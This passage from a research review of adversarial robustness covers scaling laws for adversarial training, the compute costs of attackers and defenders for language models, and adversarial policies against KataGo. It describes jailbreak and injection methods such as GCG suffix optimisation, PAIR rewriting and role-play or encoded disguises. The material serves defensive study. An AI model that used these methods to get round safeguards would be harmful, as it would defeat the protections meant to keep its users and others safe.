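where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, but it has two costs. Moving d inputs by ε each produces a shift of length ε√d, so protection against the same change per pixel needs more noise as images grow. Enough noise eventually hides what the policy needs to see.

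Certification also takes many runs of the network, because p has to be estimated from samples. Even if every noisy copy leads to the same action, certifying a shift of 2σ with 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 300 copies, 3σ takes about 5,100, and 4σ takes about 218,000. Each copy requires a full run of the network, and an agent may need a new certificate at every step.

Two methods from 2021 apply smoothing to policies. CROP, by Fan Wu and colleagues, certifies that the action in a given state will not change and computes lower bounds on the total reward. Policy smoothing, by Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, certifies the return of a whole episode. The attacker's budget is the ℓ2 norm of all the changes made during the episode, taken together, so moving every pixel by ε for 1,000 steps uses √1,000, or about 32, times the budget of a single step. Both groups tested their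 methods on small tasks such as Atari games and balancing a pole.

### What scale has achieved on image classification

The best measurements of adversarial training at scale come from image classification, because researchers have tested many models in the same way. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and reports robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly. In its main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255.

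Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of training compute:

robust accuracy (per cent) ≈ 50.86 × compute^0.01

On this curve, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a model from 60 to about 61.4 per cent. Their best model scored 60.14 per cent, but another group had already reached 71 per cent, which on this curve would take more than ten million times as much compute as their best model used. The curve therefore describes the recipes they tried, which used at most a million synthetic images, and is weak evidence about the limits of adversarial training. They also found that scaling worked much better with synthetic data than without it.

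Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the amount and quality of the data as well as the size of the network. They fitted

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lowered E. With good data, the fit recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate.

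Following this advice, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more data. It beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, by about one percentage point with the same training compute. Their largest run used 500 million samples and reached 73.71 per cent. Earlier groups had spent too much of their compute on large networks and too little on data.

The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Part of the ceiling comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network and judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had erased the original object or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49 per cent,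 and the estimate for people rises from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all members of the research team.

The record has hardly improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models for this test, none newer than 2024, and the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. The lack of new entries may reflect researchers moving on to other problems as well as the difficulty of this one.

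There has been more progress on large models trained on web data. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, is the visual part of many systems that combine images and text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version called ΔCLIP under attack from the start, using a dataset of about a billion images. Earlier groups had briefly trained a finished CLIP under attack on the much smaller ImageNet dataset. The results below are for ImageNet photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255.

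| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% |
| Best earlier CLIP with brief adversarial training | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP takes 336-by-336 colour images, or about 339,000 numbers, 12 times as many as the Atari input. A large input does not rule out substantial robustness. We cannot tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the longer adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network trained on different data.

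Other evidence on network size is mixed. Schott and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which larger models could be less robust and reducing the capacity of the deeper layers helped. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites vision experiments in which greater depth, width and amounts of unlabelled data all improved robustness, but describes the question as unresolved for language models. Differences in data may explain part of the conflict, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that a larger network helps only if its dataset grows too.

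### Robot policies that see and read

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually build one from a pretrained vision-language model, so the evidence on CLIP and similar networks is directly relevant.

The order of training seems to matter. Wang and colleagues also trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, under attack. This training ruined the model when its visual network was ordinary CLIP, but made it more robust when the network was ΔCLIP. Training directly under attack had failed in a similar way on Zhang and colleagues' walking robots. Developers who want a robust robot policy would probably do better to start with a robust visual network than to add attacks at the end of training.

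*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) also found that larger visual networks helped. It compared image transformers with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. Under adversarial training, accuracy rose with size, and the largest transformer was the most robust. However, the best adversarially trained networks were clearly less accurate than the best ordinary ones, which had no robustness to attack. The paper suggests that even larger models and better training might close the gap. Its largest network is much smaller than the vision-language models that robots now use.

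Besides pixel attacks, a robot may face changes in lighting, blocked views and scenes that look unlike its training images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models on disturbances more like these, including masks, image corruptions and changes of style, none of which used the model's gradients. On average, a tenfold increase in training data reduced the disturbances' success rate by 3.2 per cent, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4 per cent. Some models trained on carefully selected data were more robust than others trained on far more data.

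Pretraining can therefore help with everyday changes even though ordinary CLIP scores zero against an optimised attack. Training against pixel attacks may not help with everyday changes, and it made Korkmaz's Atari agents worse at handling them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation when the model runs can improve results on clean images without improving them on attacked ones, unless training has already taught the model to apply security instructions to attacked images. It mostly tested smaller vision-language models.

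All these figures measure how well a network recognises images, but a robot's success depends on more than that. A robot that misreads one frame may correct itself on the next, or the mistake may already have made it drop the object it was holding.

### Does reinforcement learning itself protect a network?

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers as if they were one-step agents. The image is the state, the predicted label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. During training, half of the predicted labels were chosen uniformly at random for exploration. Their main attack was PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly changes the image along the gradient while keeping the total change within the budget.

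On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced an ordinary six-layer network to 5 per cent accuracy and the reinforcement-trained one to 56 per cent. The attack could shift each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 7, which is 14 times the limit in RobustBench's test of the same kind. Spread evenly, that shift would change every colour value by about 32 brightness levels. Such high accuracy from a small network under so large a shift suggests that the attack was not working properly.

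Other attacks confirm this. The table gives accuracy under each; the budgets differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made to fool the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

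The harmful images still exist, and an attacker can find them by attacking an ordinary network and reusing the results. This is gradient masking, in which training hinders the attacker's search without making the network robust. Zou and colleagues found that successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions on the ordinary network but often in opposing directions on the reinforcement-trained one, where the attack therefore made little progress. Before any attack, the reinforcement-trained network's gradients were on average only about 10 per cent shorter than the ordinary network's, so it was little safer by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' first-order measure.

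Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave more convincing gains. It reached 36.3 per cent under APGD-CE, against 24.9 per cent for adversarial training alone, and 32.4 against 19.6 per cent under Square Attack. Square Attack does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot easily explain the gain there. But the reinforcement-trained networks were trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the others for 100, so longer training may explain some of the benefit.

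The effect may also depend on the unusual amount of random exploration. The robot policies in the earlier experiments learned through PPO, which also uses policy gradients, and gradient-based attacks still defeated them. If a policy survives such an attack, testers should try methods that do not need its gradients, such as a learned adversary.

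## What does adversarial training cost as models grow, and do attackers keep pace?

A developer who trains against attacks has to find them first, and the search usually takes more compute than the training. Each update also changes the policy and makes earlier attacks less effective, so the developer has to keep searching until training ends.

Adversarial training improved robustness in experiments on language models with up to 11.6 billion parameters. But when the defender doubled the compute used for training, attackers needed less than twice as much compute as before to succeed at the same rate.

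### Counting the cost

Running a network on some text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Working backwards through the network to compute gradients takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore costs about

6 × N × D operations.

A gradient attack with K steps runs K forward-backward passes through the network before the training pass can use the result. Each update therefore takes K + 1 passes instead of one, so training with a ten-step attack takes about 11 times as much compute. The true figure is somewhat lower because the attack needs gradients only for the input, not for the weights.

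On small networks, training time grows more slowly than the formula predicts. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Ong and colleagues, 2020) timed adversarial training on five Atari games. One pass through the data took an average of 26 seconds with 4-step attacks, 41 with 10 steps and 68 with 20. Each extra step added about 2.6 seconds to roughly 15 seconds that did not depend on the attack. According to the formula, going from 4 steps to 20 should multiply compute by 4.2, but training time rose by a factor of only 2.6. The formula should fit large models better, since passes through the network take up most of their training time.

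A learned adversary needs episodes of its own. If the agent trains for E episodes and the adversary for A, the total rises by a factor of

1 + A/E

which is 2 if they train equally long. On Hopper, ATLA, the method of alternating training described earlier, took 2.5 times as many steps as ordinary training.

An attacker facing a language-model agent often has no gradients, so it has to test each candidate injection by running the agent for a full episode. With 20 candidates, the developer runs 21 episodes for every one the agent learns from. Compute grows less than 21-fold because the trial episodes need only forward passes. An ordinary training episode takes 2ND operations to generate and 6ND to learn from, or 8ND in all. Twenty trials add 40ND, which makes the total six times as large. But if the attacker revises each candidate based on the last result, the trials have to run one after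 another, and the waiting time grows much more than sixfold.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

One way to reduce the computation adversarial training needs is to estimate directly how much damage an attack could do, rather than train an attacker to find out. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning).

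In one example, an agent walks home past some rocks and a bomb. Two routes earn the same return when nothing interferes, but on one of them a single wrong step leads to the bomb. Smoothing the network makes wrong steps rarer but doesn't make the agent prefer the safer route. A learned adversary would reveal the danger but would require extra episodes.

WocaR instead trains a second network, a critic, to estimate the return that the agent would collect under the worst permitted attack. For each state s′ it first finds the set A(s′) of actions that some permitted false observation could make the policy take. It then trains the critic towards

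r + γ × (the lowest value Q(s′, a′) of any action a′ in A(s′))

where r is the reward just received and Q is the critic's own current estimate. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state offers one action worth 10 and another worth 2. If the policy takes the first action whatever the attacker shows it, the target is 10.9. If a false observation can trigger the second action, the target drops to about 3. Low values spread backwards from dangerous states in this way, and the agent learns to stay away from them.

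Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the true worst-case value. The calculation can reuse steps that the agent has already taken, so it needs no new episodes. In practice, they find A(s′) with convex relaxation, which may include actions that no attack could cause, so the estimate can be too low. They also add a smoothness penalty, weighted by how much the choice of action matters in each state. In the Atari game Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

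WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. Compared with the best earlier method, a version of ATLA with a stronger learned attacker, it cut training time by half on the first three tasks and by 32 per cent on Ant. It was usually at least as robust, and on Walker2d its reward under the strongest attack was 20 per cent higher.

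On Atari games, training took about 18 hours with WocaR, 17 with the rival method RADIAL and 35 with the smoothness regulariser. Under a learned attacker in the game BankHeist, WocaR's return was 754, compared with 508 for RADIAL and 489 for the regulariser. Liang and colleagues could not include ATLA in this comparison because its developers had not made a version for the algorithm used on these games, where alternating training would have required too much computation. An attacker on Atari has to choose a change to every pixel, while the agent only chooses among a few joystick moves, so the attacker's learning problem can be harder than the agent's.

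These savings probably will not carry over to very large networks. WocaR uses convex relaxation to estimate which actions an attack could cause, and the estimates get looser as networks get wider and deeper. If the estimated set grows to include every action, the critic values each policy as if the attacker chose all the agent's later actions. That value is the same for every policy, so the agent can't learn from it. Convex relaxation also requires false observations to stay within a small range of the true one, and prompt injection has no such limit.

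Qu and colleagues avoid the search in another way. They train a new network, the student, to copy 100,000 decisions made by an existing policy, the teacher. The training pushes the student to give the teacher's action a high probability, to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other actions, and to keep its input gradients small. Each pass through the data took 18.4 seconds, 27 per cent of the time for 20-step adversarial training.

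That figure leaves out the teacher, which took between 12 and 40 hours to train. If both kinds of student use the maximum of 1,000 passes, one takes about 5 hours and the other about 19. Adding the teacher's time to both reduces the saving from 73 per cent to between 23 and 45 per cent. The evidence of robustness is also thin. All three attacks that Qu and colleagues tried follow the network's input gradients, which their training shrinks, so the apparent robustness could be gradient masking.

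### Attacks inside a language model

The K + 1 formula assumes that an attacker can change the input slightly at each step, which is impossible with tokens. GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, instead has to test many replacement tokens at each step. With 128 candidates, one step takes about 128 forward passes plus one forward and backward pass, or 44 times the compute of training on the same text once. A 64-step search takes about 2,800 times the compute of that single training pass.

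*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* used 200 new attacks and 1,000 training examples in each round of adversarial training. If no calculations were reused, searching for attacks would have taken about 70 times as much compute as training in the first round, when the search ran for 8 steps per attack, and about 560 times as much in the last round. The real ratios were probably lower, because software can reuse its calculations for the part of the text that stays the same.

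Attacking the numbers inside the model takes less compute. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then transforms these lists layer by layer. An attacker with access to the network can add a small shift to the embeddings or to the numbers at any later layer, and improve the shift by gradient descent. The K + 1 formula applies again, so training on a ten-step attack takes about 11 passes instead of 2,800. These shifts have a size, so the perturbation budget ε can again limit them.

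Two papers from 2024 developed this idea for language models. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed the hidden-layer activations. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings of models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their models then resisted ordinary text attacks, including GCG, much better, although they had not been trained on such attacks.

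A shift in the embeddings may not correspond to any text a person could send. The developer may therefore train against impossible attacks, while a real attack, such as a polite, persuasive email, may move the embeddings much further than ε allows. Resisting these shifts is weak evidence of safety until someone tests the model with real text, as Xhonneux and colleagues did.

### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

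*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers two families of open models. The ten Pythia models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters in the form used, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models in the study have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on far more text.

The researchers replaced each model's output layer so that the model would choose between two labels, and trained it on 20,000 examples of one task. The tasks included natural ones, such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, or picking the less harmful of two chatbot conversations, and artificial ones, such as checking whether two passwords matched. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

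All three attacks added a short string to the end of the text:

- RandomToken tried ten random tokens, then another ten, until one set worked or the budget ran out.
- GCG improved a string of ten tokens.
- BEAST built a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. It did not need gradients.

Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the task of identifying the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

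Chance had a large effect too. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) compared copies of the same Pythia model from slightly different points near the end of pretraining, and repeated the later training with different random seeds. These differences could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Comparing one small model with one large model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

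The attacker's side was much more regular. Attack success rose smoothly with compute and roughly followed

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κᵃ

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the compute spent on one attack, and c and a depend on the model and task. While success is rare, ρ is close to c × κᵃ, so if a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the success rate. The curve has no point at which further effort stops paying.

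### What adversarial training added

Each round of adversarial training had four steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, optimising the strings against the current model.
2. Add the results to a pool of attacked examples.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data, favouring recent attacks and those that the model handled worst.
4. Train on them with the correct labels.

The GCG search grew from 8 steps to 64 during training because weak attacks soon stopped working. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to keep total compute roughly similar.

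On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds of adversarial training. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as the attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

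Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to become equally robust. They still needed more compute in total, because the compute per round grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A round on the 6.7-billion-parameter model takes 54 times as much compute as one on the 124-million-parameter model, but the larger model did not learn 54 times as fast. This favours large models when attacks are scarce, for instance because people write them by hand, and small models when compute is scarce.

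Comparing models after the same number of rounds of adversarial training can be misleading. Howe and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger models settled at higher robustness, but warned that smaller ones might catch up with more training. In the later experiments, models of every size reached attack success rates below 5 per cent. Large models kept any advantage they started with but did not extend it.

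### When the attack string moves

Robustness to GCG carried over to BEAST and to a GCG search with twice as many steps, but it depended on where the attacker put the adversarial string. When the string moved from the end of the text to 90 per cent of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it moved to the start, no model was reliably protected, although the researchers ran this test, which needed more compute, with only one random seed.

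Howe and colleagues suggest that large models trained against adversarial strings at the end of the input may learn a shortcut, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. That rule could also work against a string near the end, but not against one at the start.

Training on a weak attack gave less consistent results. In the 2024 experiments, training on random tokens protected only the larger models against GCG. In the later, larger set of experiments, the small models benefited more, with attack success rates falling from above 95 per cent to below 75 per cent. The evidence that scale helps a defence generalise is therefore mixed, and it is strongest where models trained on a strong attack face a slightly changed version of it.

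In the small robot and Atari experiments, protection depended on the kind of disturbance used in training. The same limit appears here in models up to a million times larger than a robot policy, where moving the same kind of string to a different position was enough to weaken the protection.

### How much does doubling the defence buy?

To compare the two sides, the FAR.AI researchers plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needed to succeed 2 per cent of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope β means

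attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)^β

A slope (β) of 1 would mean that doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs. On the spam task, all the slopes were below 1. The paper gives no exact values, but if β were 0.5, doubling adversarial training compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Making attacks require ten times as much compute would then take 100 times as much adversarial training compute. If β were 0.8, it would take about 18 times as much.

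The gap widens if both sides keep adding compute. Again with β = 0.5, suppose attacker and defender each double their compute ten times. The attacker now has 1,024 times as much as before but needs only 32 times as much to keep its success rate at 2 per cent, so it has 32 times what it needs. If the odds of success rise in proportion to compute, its success rate climbs to about 40 per cent.

Defenders also start from far more compute than attackers. In the February 2025 version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the defence axis is marked from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of pretraining compute and the attack axis from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, so the defender's range is 10,000 times higher. But the defender trains once, while the attack figure is for a single text, so 10,000 attacks on that scale use as much compute as the defence.

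*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk on the project's earlier results, described a trade-off more favourable to defenders, in which doubling adversarial training doubled the effort attackers needed. Gleave still considered the balance heavily in favour of attackers because of the difference in scale. The slopes below 1 found later make the defender's position worse.

### Could larger models eventually favour the defender?

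The FAR.AI researchers give one reason for optimism, which is that the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left on the plot. When the defender uses a given share of pretraining compute, the attacker needs a larger share to attack a larger model. In the formula, c grows with model size even though β stays below 1. A defender who increases model size along with adversarial training moves from one line to the next, and could gain on the attacker faster than any single line suggests. If the trend continues, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

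Compute here is measured as a share of pretraining compute. Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, so a fixed number of attack steps uses the same share at every size. The higher lines therefore show that larger models take more attack steps to break. Developers now train on far more text, which increases pretraining compute but not the compute an attack needs. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on roughly 60 times as many tokens as Pythia, and at that ratio the same attack uses one-sixtieth of the share. The Pythia lines therefore do not predict what share of pretraining compute an attack on a current model would use.

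The extrapolation also assumes that the attack stays the same. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack string changed position, and a real attacker can choose where to put it. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which have one right answer and no tools to misuse, whereas someone attacking an agent can pursue many goals and write persuasive text.

Another assumption is that the defender relies on adversarial training with GCG. The researchers point out that training with attacks inside the model, which take less compute, might raise the slope. Developers can also add other defences, such as a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability (a high "surprise score"), since attack strings are often gibberish. This filter did poorly in a small test. BEAST raised the highest surprise score in only 2 of 21 texts, and ordinary texts varied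 so much that no cut-off separated them from the attacked ones.

Gleave argued in his talk that larger models are more valuable targets, which may give attackers more reason to try to break them. The balance between attackers and defenders may therefore not improve, even if larger models are harder to break.

### What jailbreaks cost in 2026

More recent measurements cover chat models, which are closer to the systems people use. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations needed for three kinds of jailbreak:

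- GCG again tests 128 candidates at each step.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal.
- JailBroken wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play or an encoded message.

A safety judge model with 8 billion parameters checks the response at every step. The attacker gets at most ten steps, which is very few for GCG, since Hofer and colleagues used 800 in their attacks on agents.

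The GCG attack needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50 per cent success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Most of that increase came from model size, since the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each attack step therefore takes about 15 times as much compute. The attack needed only about a third more steps. The larger model was also somewhat more resistant, as GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99 to 73 per cent.

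Larger models were only slightly more resistant to the attacks that need less compute. PAIR's success rate fell from 99 to 97 per cent and JailBroken's from 99 to 94. JailBroken's compute rose by a factor of only 2.8, but this number is hard to interpret. The smallest model needs so little compute to reply that the judge accounts for nearly all of the total, and an attacker who reads the replies would not need a judge.

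Attackers can also save compute by preparing an attack on a small model and using it on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The strings succeeded on 15 per cent of requests, a much lower rate than for a direct attack on the small model, and the rate soon levelled off. But each optimisation step took about a sixteenth of the compute it would have taken on Qwen3-8B.

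### Does reinforcement learning raise the attacker's cost?

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two sets of models to separate the effects of training. One set comes from Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters and a version available from each stage of its training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

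Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning specifically for safety. Each cell below gives the compute, in trillions of operations, needed for a 50 per cent success rate, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before these stages | 59.3; 100% | 11.2; 100% | 9.2; 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | not reached; 31% | not reached; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
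| After preference training | 521.2; 52% | 79.9; 75% | 40.9; 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached; 36% | 31.3; 98% | 21.2; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0; 67% | 44.8; 75% | 24.5; 83% |

Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training removed some of that resistance. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made ready-made prompts that disguise harmful requests much more effective, but barely changed the results for GCG. This last stage did not reward refusals, so it is not surprising that they got weaker.

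Safety training by reinforcement learning raised the attacker's cost by 43 per cent for PAIR and 16 per cent for JailBroken, but lowered it for GCG. Within ten steps, GCG never reached a 50 per cent success rate against the original Qwen3-4B, but it did against the safety-trained version. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training's use of natural-language adversarial prompts, which do not cover the odd strings GCG produces. The comparison rests on a single pair of models.

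The average compute needed for an attack can also hide weak points, which matters because an attacker may want help with only one kind of harm. When JailBroken was used against the safety-trained model, reaching a 50 per cent success rate took about five times as much compute for harassment, the hardest category, as for cybercrime, the easiest. For cybercrime, an attacker gained more per unit of compute from the safety-trained model than from the original.

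### Reasoning time as a defence

A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, instead of training it more. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). More reasoning made several kinds of attack less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though the models had no adversarial training for these tasks. More reasoning did not help in every case, and the researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

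Extra reasoning adds computation to every request, hostile or not, while adversarial training adds it only during training. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning take about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations. Adversarial training that used 1 per cent of the pretraining compute of the Pythia model of that size would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰. The extra reasoning therefore uses more compute in total after about nine million requests, which a popular service can receive in a day. It also increases the compute needed by an attacker who has to run the model many times, since every trial includes the extra reasoning.

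Later work found that longer reasoning improves robustness only under certain conditions. In the attacked-image experiments described earlier, for example, models needed suitable training to benefit. Tong Wu and colleagues, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), found that smaller open models could also gain from longer reasoning if it was hidden from attackers, but became less robust if attackers could see it. A long chain of reasoning gives an attacker more places to cause a harmful step, even if the final answer is safe.

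This matters in practice for agents because a harmful tool call mid-task can do damage before the model reaches its final answer. Long contexts can also help attackers in another way. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites 2024 work in which attackers jailbroke leading models by filling a long context with examples of bad behaviour, and succeeded more often as the context grew.

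## Did adversarial training protect superhuman Go programs?

Programs that play the board game Go resemble the robot agents more than FAR.AI's text classifiers do, because they learn by reinforcement learning and act over hundreds of moves. They also play far better than any human. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly attacked the strongest open-source Go program, and both the researchers and the program's developers have trained it to resist. The training stopped nearly all attacks of the kind used in training, but new adversaries trained against the defended program still beat it.

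### Why Go is a strong test

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a visit, so more visits mean more computation per move. KataGo learns by playing games against itself (self-play) and training the network to predict the winner and the moves the search prefers.

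The 2022 network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each, or about 47 million parameters. That is more than 1,500 times as many as the Humanoid policy in the robot experiments has, but far fewer than a current language model has. The network is clearly strong at Go. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网 [Guancha], 2026) describes a July 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won 2–1, but with a two-stone handicap that put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game.

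Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect robustness in Go. The program is far above human level, and an attacker can choose only among a limited set of legal moves. Every opponent is also trying to make the program lose, so ordinary training already resembles adversarial training. To put this formally, let u(π, ρ) be the chance that policy π beats policy ρ when they play both colours equally often. The safest policy solves

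max over π of [ min over ρ of u(π, ρ) ]

which has the same form as the objective for false observations. Ignoring draws, the best possible value is 1/2, and an idealised version of self-play would reach it. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst case falls below that:

exploitability = 1/2 − min over ρ of u(π, ρ)

Any adversary's win rate gives a lower limit on a program's exploitability. An adversary that wins 97 per cent of its games proves an exploitability of at least 0.47. An adversary's losses are very weak evidence that the program is robust, because a better adversary may exist.

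### The original attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that could affect KataGo only by playing legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary started with random weights and played whole games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo.
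2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would play as it does.
3. It first faced an early version of KataGo with no search. When its win rate was high enough, it moved on to later versions and then to more search.

Training the first adversary took as much computation as one Nvidia V100 chip does in 20 days, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

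Researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An amateur could have saved the ring by capturing the stones inside it first.

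This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits and a network of only about 1 million parameters. Wang and colleagues put its training compute at 14 per cent of KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10 per cent.

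The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs whom KataGo easily beats, so it must be beating KataGo through a specific weakness. People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, used the cyclic attack by hand to beat a leading KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

### Three defences and their results

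Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's own adversarial training, a longer contest between attacker and defender, and a different type of network. The table gives the main results. Every attacker used 600 visits, and the last column includes the compute for any earlier adversary that the attacker started from.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
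|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, same defence | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, same defence with newer attacks | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
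| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
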